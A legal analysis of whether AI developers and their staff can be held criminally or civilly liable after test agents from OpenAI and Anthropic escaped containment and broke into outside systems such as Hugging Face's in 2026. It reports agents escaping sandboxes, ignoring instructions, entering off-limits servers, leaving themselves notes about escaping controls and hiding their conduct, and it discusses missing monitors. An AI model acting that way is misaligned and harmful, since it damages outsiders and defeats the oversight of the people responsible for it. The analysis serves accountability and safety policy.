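### Why lies are easier to prosecute

Prosecutors can usually identify who wrote a false statement, when they wrote it and who read it. They can then compare the statement with what the writer had already seen and ask a jury to infer why the two differ. But a risky design often results from dozens of decisions by people who each understood part of the danger, and it may not break any criminal law. Federal law broadly forbids lying to the government and obstructing its investigations, but it has no general crime of carelessly testing a dangerous product.

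A jury acquitted Forkner despite his messages, so written evidence does not guarantee a conviction. Concealment does not always lead to charges against individuals either, since nobody at Cruise faced any. These five well-known cases are not a representative sample, so they do not show how often either happens.

For *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies from 2001 to 2014. In 104 of them, or 34 per cent, prosecutors also charged individual officers or employees. They charged 414 people in total, most of them middle managers or lower-level staff.

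Garrett's figures show that a company's admission of a crime has usually not led to charges against anyone who worked there. But they cover only companies that reached such agreements, not those that pleaded guilty or that prosecutors never charged. They also don't show in how many of the other 202 cases prosecutors could have convicted a guilty employee. In some, the evidence may have been as scattered as it was at Cruise.

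The title of Garrett's article calls companies scapegoats, because they pay while the people responsible go free. Sullivan's and Forkner's supporters made the opposite complaint, that a company and its leaders had sacrificed an employee. Both can happen under the same system, because shareholders pay the company's fine and prosecutors, if they charge anyone, tend to charge a person whose name is on the damaging message.

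Prosecutors charged Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive of the blood-testing company Theranos, with defrauding investors. A jury convicted her in 2022, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Holmes had made many of the false claims herself. The head of an AI company who personally assured investors or regulators that its agents could not escape, knowing that they had, would be in a worse legal position than one who only approved a badly contained test.

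OpenAI's executives therefore face legal risk from the emailed warning about monitoring and their reported reply mainly because of what the company said afterwards. If the executives later told a federal investigator that nobody had raised concerns before July, prosecutors would have a much simpler case than any under the CFAA, because they would not need to explain how an agent works or decide who "accessed" Hugging Face.

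### Justice Department policy since 2015

The Justice Department has tried for years to get companies to give up evidence against their own people. In September 2015, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates issued a memo that made credit for cooperating conditional on handing over all relevant facts about every individual involved. Companies could previously earn some credit without identifying the wrongdoers. Yates also told prosecutors to investigate individuals from the start, to have a plan for resolving the individual cases before settling with the company, and not to protect individuals through that settlement except in extraordinary circumstances.

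Later officials kept the principle but changed its scope. In November 2018, Rod Rosenstein narrowed the requirement to people who were "substantially involved" in the misconduct, because identifying everyone with a minor role was delaying cases. Lisa Monaco restored the broader version in October 2021. In September 2022, she added that companies must hand over important evidence quickly, and that prosecutors should try to finish investigating individuals before or at the same time as they settle with the company.

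For example, Ticketmaster received credit in its agreement, made under Rosenstein's version, partly because it eventually gave prosecutors "information about the individuals involved in the misconduct". The agreement did not protect any individual from prosecution.

In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Criminal Division, changed the emphasis again, writing that the department's first priority was to prosecute individual criminals and that not all corporate misconduct warrants federal prosecution. Under his revised policy, prosecutors will not charge a company that voluntarily reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless aggravating circumstances exist, such as particularly serious harm. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can normally expect a non-prosecution agreement. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for nearly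 all its corporate criminal cases, with an exception for antitrust.

When a company does not qualify, prosecutors must still weigh a longer list of factors, including how serious and widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company has a history of it, how well its compliance programme worked, how a prosecution would affect innocent employees and shareholders, and whether charging individuals would be enough. Repeated escapes by a developer's agents would count against the developer on several of these factors.

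A company must normally report a matter before the government is about to learn of it anyway. If a crime had occurred and Anthropic had promptly told the department, it would have a better claim than OpenAI to have met this requirement. Anthropic found its intrusions itself, before the two victims it reached had noticed them, whereas Hugging Face went to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Announcing the matter publicly does not replace reporting it to the department.

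These rules favour companies that investigate themselves, but they make the investigation risky for employees. To earn full credit, a developer would have to give prosecutors the facts about anyone involved, including an engineer who had misjudged an alarm. If she explained her decision to the company's outside lawyers, the attorney-client privilege over that conversation would belong to the company, because she is not their client. The company could waive the privilege and give prosecutors her answers without her consent.

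## Can negligence law reach what hacking law cannot?

Negligence law can cover careless testing, which the CFAA cannot, but it usually compensates only for personal injury or property damage. A company that spent money investigating a break-in may have suffered neither.

Judges in each state developed most of negligence law, so the rules vary. California's rules matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking too little care, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion or knew of it. The CFAA's bar on suits over negligent design applies only to claims under that Act.

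### Do developers owe strangers any care?

A developer can owe a duty of care to people it has never dealt with, just as a driver owes one to pedestrians. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of case law that judges often follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence also covers models that a company uses only internally, like most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

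The duty of care can include guarding against other people's crimes. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation keeping anthrax must take care to prevent someone from stealing it and using it to kill. An AI agent that can hack is a simpler case because it can do harm without anyone stealing it.

Some courts decide whether a duty of care exists by asking how foreseeable the harm was on the facts of each case. A developer could then get the case dismissed early by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) proposes that courts instead decide duty using clear rules that favour claimants, and examine foreseeability closely only when deciding breach and causation. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help a company that lost money.

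### How much care is enough?

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the size of the loss if it did, and the burden of precautions. Under his formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability multiplied by the loss.

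Suppose a developer could completely isolate a hacking test for $200,000, and an escape would cost outsiders $30 million. If the chance of an escape is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $30,000, which is less than the isolation would cost, so leaving it out is not negligent. At 2 per cent, the expected loss rises to $600,000, and leaving out the isolation is negligent. The threshold is about 0.67 per cent, or one escape in 150 tests.

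Records of earlier escapes are the best evidence of that probability. A developer can defend the 0.1 per cent figure if it had one escape in its last 1,000 similar tests, but not if it had 20. A developer that never counted can't assume the lower figure, because the court asks what a careful company would have known. Anthropic did not discover its April intrusion until July, which helps it against a charge that requires knowledge. In a negligence case, though, failing to look could itself be a breach of the duty of care.

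The calculation also depends on whether the developer considers the risk from one run or from the whole test. Anthropic found intrusions in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 500 independent runs has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one intrusion. Isolation protects all 500 runs, so the developer should compare its cost with the risk from the whole test. Most intrusions, however, would probably cost far less than $30 million.

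California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). Such escapes would be strong evidence of negligence if many happened before July and reached other organisations' computers. They would be weaker evidence if most came later or if the agents only moved from one part of OpenAI's network to another. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court would need those details to estimate the probability of an escape.

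OpenAI had already partly isolated its test, so the court would consider what further precautions it should have taken. Monitoring is the obvious one, because OpenAI already had the software and running it on the hacking tests might have cost little. Anthropic may have missed an even cheaper precaution: trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and a defendant may answer that everyone in its industry does the same thing. Custom is useful evidence, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a storm because their crews had no working radios and missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still found the tugs at fault because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting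 new devices.

AI developers have little settled custom to rely on. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that claimants would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. This is harder while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging, according to the article. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI would struggle to use even that custom as a defence, because it monitored much of its other work but not these tests.

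A claimant may be able to prove breach without the company's internal records. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI models. Under it, if a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional civil wrong if a human did it, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness.

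This rule would help Hugging Face more than Anthropic's victims. OpenAI's agents ignored their instructions and broke into a company they knew was off limits, which looks like a malfunction. Anthropic's models had instructions to attack, so the victims would do better to rely on the human mistake about the internet connection.

### Would more care have prevented the break-in?

The claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had been careful. OpenAI's estimate that its improved monitors would have raised the alarm before the breach is some evidence of this, but the claimant would have to show that the July version would also have caught the agents.

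Ramakrishnan points out that judges often accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell into the sea, and by the time his shipmates realised he was gone, nobody had seen him for over five hours. The captain decided not to search. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the man, but the appeals court awarded full damages.

The harm must also be the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. Running a hacking agent with poor containment is careless mainly because the agent might break into someone's computers, so an intrusion is that kind of harm. The developer does not have to foresee which company the agent will enter. California's complaint alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

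OpenAI could argue that its agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. That is a reasonable defence for the first escape, but it is less convincing for the tests OpenAI restarted on 7 July, because by then its staff knew that agents had already taken over the same package server. California law would not let OpenAI defend itself simply by arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously.

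A developer could also blame the victim's weak security. Under California's comparative fault rule, this would usually reduce the damages rather than defeat the claim. If a company loses $2 million and the jury finds it 25 per cent responsible for leaving a password exposed, it recovers $1.5 million. A few states still use an older rule under which a victim who was even slightly careless normally gets nothing.

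*Carroll Towing* involved a careless victim. A tug's crew had helped set a barge adrift, and Hand used his formula to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that failed to install a cheap security update. California argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's agents, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). That argument is persuasive for expensive defences against a new kind of attacker, but not for basic precautions that the victim already needed against ordinary criminals.

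### Why financial loss is often not enough

Many negligence claims over AI intrusions may fail because of the economic loss rule, which usually prevents claimants from recovering financial loss unless it results from injury to them or damage to their property. Courts generally treat this rule as a limit on the duty of care, so a claim can fail even if the developer was plainly careless.

In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), one of the leading cases, a dry dock company damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had chartered the boat lost the use of it during the repairs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they could not recover their losses from the dry dock, because the propeller was not theirs. One accident can cost many people money, and courts worry that compensating all of them would create almost unlimited liability.

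Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and makes plausible remarks about the market, and a listener loses money by acting on them. The trader owes the listener nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. Existing negligence law would treat a developer much the same way if its AI model defrauded a stranger.

Another of Ramakrishnan's examples closely resembles the 2026 intrusions. An AI model repeatedly enters a company's online database without damaging anything or causing any data loss. The company spends a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. The model's conduct might violate the CFAA if courts treated the model as capable of breaking the law, but tort law offers the company no remedy.

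Ramakrishnan cites *Intel v. Hamidi*, a 2003 decision of the California Supreme Court. A former Intel employee sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with someone's belongings. It lost because the emails neither damaged its computers nor impaired their operation. The time staff spent dealing with the emails did not count as harm to the computers.

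Hamidi didn't breach any security barriers, whereas OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 production servers and took control of a cluster. Hugging Face could argue that this impaired its machines. But trespass to chattels requires intentional interference, so in a negligence suit Hugging Face would have to persuade the court that the same facts amount to property damage. Courts disagree, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data or a disabled system counts as property damage.

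The table shows how much depends on what an agent does after it enters the computers of a cold-storage warehouse.

| What happens | Type of loss | Likely result in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies files, and the warehouse pays $80,000 for an investigation | Financial loss only | The claim probably fails |
| The agent deletes the stock records, and staff spend weeks rebuilding them | Possibly property damage | Courts could disagree |
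| The agent turns off the refrigeration, and the warehouse's own meat spoils | Property damage | The warehouse can recover the value of the meat and some related lost profits |
| Restaurants lose business because the meat never arrives | Financial loss only | The restaurants' claims probably fail |
| The agent opens a valve, and leaking refrigerant injures a worker | Personal injury | The worker can recover medical costs and lost wages |

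The main exception to the economic loss rule is for people who have a special relationship with the defendant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, even though the restaurant's landlord had hired the builder. The comparison with OpenAI is weak because the builder's work was partly for the restaurant's benefit, whereas OpenAI's tests were not for Hugging Face's benefit.

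The same court refused to extend this exception in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), which followed a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Thousands of residents moved away for months, and local businesses lost customers. The court held that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence, partly because it saw no clear way to limit who could claim. A company has a better argument if an agent entered its servers. The agent's logs can be used to identify such companies, so a court could compensate them without also compensating everyone who did business with them.

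Other states may be more generous to plaintiffs. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees of a Pittsburgh hospital group sue over stolen personal data, even though their losses were only financial. The employer had required them to provide the data and stored it on an internet-connected computer. That decision would help people suing a company that lost their data more than it would help a company suing the developer whose agent broke in.

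Hugging Face might have a contract claim, because OpenAI was its customer. If its terms of service forbade what the agents did, Hugging Face could sue for breach without proving negligence, though the agreement might limit damages. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face demanded $100 million. Hugging Face would have to prove its losses whichever type of claim it brought.

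Ramakrishnan wants courts to go further and recognise a new duty to take care not to create or release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional wrong if a human did it. One argument is that developers promised governments they would guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated them less as a result. Another is that a developer made the agent and its tendencies, so it has a closer connection to the harm than someone who merely taught a criminal to code has.

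A 2023 decision of New York's highest court offers some support, because it allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial. The bank knew or should have known that the employee was likely to commit fraud. A victim of OpenAI's agents could make a similar argument from the company's warnings in May and June. But an AI agent is not legally an employee, so a court would have to extend the decision considerably.

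### Liability without carelessness

For some activities, the law imposes strict liability, which means the defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do either are strictly liable for the resulting injuries because these activities are uncommon and can endanger others even when done carefully.

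Weil thinks courts consider too narrow a range of choices in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he predicts that courts will similarly ask whether AI developers followed established safety practices, not whether they should have built a particular system. In OpenAI's case, a court might spend weeks on the package server and never consider whether it was reasonable to train a hacking model for persistence. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to consider both the server and the training.

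Several writers doubt that courts will impose strict liability, or that they should. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to do so if they regard AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would discourage developers from offering useful services, because they would pay all the costs but receive only part of the benefits. For example, a beginner might learn enough about coding from a model to hack into someone's cryptocurrency wallet and steal from it. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should pay just because its model taught coding well.

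Ramakrishnan also notes that courts generally apply strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, and that the latest Restatement excludes activities in common use. These objections are weaker for the July intrusions because OpenAI was using the agents itself, and few organisations test experimental hacking models on that scale. The public benefits when developers measure how dangerous their models are, but it would still benefit if developers paid for the damage these tests caused.

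Claimants would face two other obstacles. They would have to show that a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, but OpenAI's case looks more like ordinary carelessness because monitors were missing. The doctrine also covers mainly physical harm. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School, who argued in Tech Policy Press that advanced AI is ultrahazardous, concedes that courts would have to stretch it to cover financial loss and data theft. Strict liability would therefore remove the need to prove carelessness but might not solve Hugging Face's main problem.

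The idea goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) notes that English courts have since confined the rule to isolated escapes from land. This weakens the comparison with agents escaping from a sandbox.

Weil helped design a more targeted solution, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. The bill would make a developer liable for an agent's conduct if a human would have committed a civil wrong by doing the same thing, and if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. It could apply, for example, if a user asks an agent to start a profitable online business and the agent steals people's identities and hides what it did. The judge or jury would presume that the agent had the state of mind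 they would infer if a human had acted similarly, so no one would have to find a guilty employee.

An advocacy group that sued OpenAI in September wants to hold the company more directly responsible, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Employers are already liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, and applying the same rule to AI agents could give victims a remedy for financial loss. Ramakrishnan objects that a model can behave reasonably even when its developer does not. For example, a user might trick a model with a convincing lie that the developer's monitors should have caught. In that case, asking whether the model was careless would let a careless developer escape liability.

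### When nobody sold the product

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Courts have not settled whether software is a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that an AI chatbot was one. Treating commercial AI agents as products would help some of the people they injure.

Product liability would be much less useful to the victims of the July tests, because its rules apply to products that a business sells or otherwise distributes. OpenAI never released the research model that most of the agents ran on. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but OpenAI was running its own copies. Ramakrishnan says that product liability does not cover such internal use, while negligence does.

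Congress could change this. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products. Hawley compares them to a defective toy car that injures a child. The bill would help Hugging Face only if it also covered systems that a developer had not supplied to anyone, because classifying an AI system as a product would not by itself make an internal test a sale.

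### When officers must pay

A company officer is personally liable in negligence for what she did or failed to do, not because of her rank. California's leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). Frances T. lived in a condominium complex with a crime problem. After a burglary, she installed extra outdoor lights, but the board of the owners' association ordered her to remove them. She turned them off, and an intruder then attacked and robbed her in her home.

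The California Supreme Court let Frances T. sue the directors personally as well as the association. Directors are liable if they personally direct or take part in negligent conduct. They can also be liable if they knew or should have known that a hazard under their control could injure someone and carelessly failed to act. The claimant must show that a reasonably careful person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. She had told the board about the danger, which made her case stronger.

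The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned top executives about poor monitoring gave them similar notice. If an agent from a poorly monitored test later disabled a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the patient could argue that the executives knew of the hazard, could have fixed it and chose speed instead. An executive who never saw the warning and had no role in testing would be much harder to sue.

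Hugging Face would have a weaker claim because its loss was financial. *Frances T.* concerned physical injury, and the California Supreme Court had earlier observed that courts mostly held officers personally liable for physical injury. An executive's bad decision may breach her duty to her own company but not any duty to outsiders.

In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, seeking to hold Altman personally liable for harms that the state attributes to ChatGPT. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the claims include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, and the complaint discusses a teenager's suicide. The case could show how much personal involvement a court requires to hold the head of a large AI company liable, but it does not concern an intrusion, and it involves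 physical harm that most of the 2026 intrusions did not cause.

### Can carelessness be a crime?

Criminal negligence normally requires much more than the carelessness that makes someone liable for damages. Under the Model Penal Code, the defendant must have failed to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that failure must be a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done. In the isolation example, a developer that ignored a 2 per cent chance of escape saved $200,000 but created an expected loss of $600,000. A jury could easily find that negligent but might hesitate to find it criminal. If an alarm had shown a 50 per cent chance of escape, the expected loss would be $15 million, or 75 times the cost of isolation, and the failure would look much more like a gross departure.

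A prosecutor also needs a statute that punishes negligence. Most crimes of negligence involve death, and some involve serious injury, because legislatures consider these harms grave enough to punish even when they are unintended. Arizona prosecutors could not have charged Uber's backup driver with negligent homicide if the car had crashed into an empty shop and killed no one.

Congress does sometimes punish carelessness that injures nobody. The Clean Water Act makes it a crime to pollute rivers negligently. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor in Alaska after a worker's digger broke an oil pipeline beside a river. The supervisor was at home at the time, but he was responsible for the project and had failed to protect the pipeline. He received six months in prison. The court held that ordinary negligence was enough to convict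 him.

Negligent hacking is not a federal crime because Congress has never made it one, and federal courts cannot create crimes. When Congress amended the CFAA in 1986, it deliberately protected people who carelessly entered someone else's computer. That was sensible for ordinary users, who might otherwise have been prosecuted for a typing mistake, but it is less sensible for the few companies that run powerful hacking agents, which are more like businesses handling oil beside a river. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the British law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence.

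The economist Dean Baker thinks existing law already goes far enough. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) compares AI companies that test without proper safeguards to drunk drivers. He argues that both greatly increase the risk of an accident and should face criminal penalties. He expects little from the Trump administration's Justice Department but thinks states could prosecute.

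The comparison with drunk driving works well as a moral argument, because a developer that ignores clear warnings also exposes strangers to danger for its own benefit. But legislatures made drunk driving a crime and set a measurable limit, usually a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent, so police can arrest a drunk driver before anyone gets hurt. No comparable law sets a limit for AI testing, and experts have not agreed on what it should be.

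Without such a law, prosecutors usually have to wait for a serious injury or death. One of Baker's examples is an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. State prosecutors could consider manslaughter or negligent homicide charges if they could prove gross carelessness and causation. Another example is an AI system that scrambles a bank's records beyond repair, which might cause far greater financial losses than the crashes but would probably not be a crime of negligence.

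Baker's title also assumes that Altman is the driver. A drunk driver personally controls the car, whereas many people at OpenAI decided how to run the hacking tests. Prosecutors would have to show that Altman himself was grossly careless, for example by rejecting a specific warning that the tests were endangering lives.

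## What have governments and victims done about the 2026 intrusions?

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI, Anthropic or any of their staff over the intrusions. State attorneys general have demanded documents, and California has sued OpenAI under two civil laws that do not require proof that anyone intended to hack.

### What federal officials have said

President Trump told prosecutors to prioritize AI hacking cases more than a month before the Hugging Face attack. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 4 of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA and federal identity fraud and wire fraud laws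 against people who use AI to enter or damage computers illegally, including those who use AI agents to take data for an unlawful purpose.

A developer that runs its own agents is using AI, so this wording does not exempt OpenAI. But section 4 applies only to illegal access, and the CFAA still determines what is illegal. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that section 4 creates no new offences. The two fraud laws also require proof of the defendant's state of mind. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and identity fraud requires the defendant to act knowingly, so a prosecutor could not convict OpenAI merely by showing that its agents used strangers' login details.

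The FBI declined to comment when OpenAI disclosed the attack in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In mid-September, FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that autonomous attacks were "the new frontier". When Senator Josh Hawley asked about them, Patel replied that the bureau had to use its resources against people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then altered and spread.

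Neither description fits the July attack, because nobody has suggested that OpenAI built its research model to commit crimes, and no criminal took the model from the company. Patel did not say what the FBI would do about a developer whose test went wrong. Taken literally, his first remark would put OpenAI outside the bureau's priorities, but he was talking about resources, and the Justice Department decides whom to charge.

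Attorney General Todd Blanche was more open to a case. He ruled out regulating AI but promised an investigation if "anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". This commits him to very little, because the dispute is about whether anyone did. Tucker reported both men's remarks on 24 September and noted that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation.

No federal investigation or charge appears to have become public since then. An investigation could still be under way, because the Justice Department usually refuses to confirm investigations and grand juries meet in secret. Hugging Face said in July that it had informed law enforcement, so federal agents may have evidence that the public has not seen. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, which would give them until July 2031.

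Congress has been more open about what it is doing. Senator Hawley, a Republican, began investigating OpenAI on 10 September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He directed his criticism at the company's leaders (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Senators cannot charge anyone, but a congressional committee can demand documents and testimony, and knowingly lying to it is a crime.

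### Letters and subpoenas from the states

Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the start of August, warning him to preserve records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They represent Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah.

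According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition of states demanded that OpenAI keep all relevant records, protect employees from retaliation for reporting harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The records to be kept included notes that an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.

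OpenAI could legally ignore the demand to stop testing, because a letter like this is not a court order. The demand to keep records has more force. If a company destroys evidence after such a warning, a judge may let a jury assume that the evidence was damaging, and a prosecutor may treat the destruction as obstruction.

The attorneys general said OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, and gave consumer protection and data privacy laws as examples. Pennsylvania's announcement also says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the company was testing it internally. A business that has not offered a product to consumers can argue that consumer protection law does not cover it.

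Alabama went further in late August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued OpenAI a subpoena, which, unlike the letter, a court can enforce. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reported that Marshall wanted to know whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws.

Delaware has served one too, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The state's Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure a year earlier, and OpenAI made commitments about safety oversight during that review. If the July tests broke those commitments, Delaware might have a complaint that other states do not.

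### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants. It names no executives, but it lists "Does 1-100" as placeholders. These let a claimant in California add people or companies whose role it discovers later, so an executive could still become a defendant.

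Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring such signs and missing them involve quite different degrees of fault, and the state has not yet had to choose between the two.

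The state also alleges attacks on other targets, including databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

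The gap between 80 and 27 does not prove deception. OpenAI might have left out incidents that never reached anyone else's computers, or found some of them only recently. The state would have a better case if OpenAI had published the 27 as a complete list, or if the missing incidents included break-ins at outside organisations.

OpenAI's cooperation is also in dispute. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The suit gives him another way to get internal documents, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant evidence from the other.

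OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix it, and would continue to work with Bonta's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic, Meta and Google have indeed disclosed similar failures, and none of the state actions described here is against Anthropic. But being singled out is not normally a defence, and none of the other companies has disclosed an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face.

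### Why California did not sue for hacking

California's hacking law, section 502, would have been an awkward choice because the state would have had to prove a knowing act. The right to sue under that law also belongs to the computer's owner or lessee, and the state did not own Hugging Face's servers.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the attorney general can enforce it without having suffered any loss. An "unlawful" practice is one that breaks some other law, so Bonta would have to prove knowing access if he relied on section 502. The other two categories are easier for him because they don't require that proof.

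To prove that OpenAI's statements were "fraudulent" under this statute, the state must show that they were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the statements. For example, if a storage company advertises that guards patrol its building all night, but the guards go home at ten, the advertisement can break the law even if the manager sincerely believed it.

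For OpenAI, the equivalent of the advertisement would be its statements about secure test environments and robust monitoring. OpenAI ran its monitoring software on much of its other work but not on the hacking tests. A judge would have to consider the exact wording of each statement, because "we monitor our models" might be misleading even if "we monitor many of our models" is not. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports a more specific allegation that OpenAI did not put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

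Courts have not settled on one definition of an "unfair" practice. Under a common definition, the judge weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, similar to how courts judge negligence. The state can use the same evidence about missing monitors and the restart on 7 July that Hugging Face would use in a negligence suit. The economic loss rule does not block the state's claim, because the state is asking for penalties and court orders instead of damages for a victim's financial loss.

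The procedure also helps the state. Bonta only has to prove his case on the balance of probabilities. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants in such cases have no right to a jury, so a judge would decide whether OpenAI's testing was unfair.

### What the state could win

According to Xinhua, California is seeking court orders to stop the practices and remove the alleged danger, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

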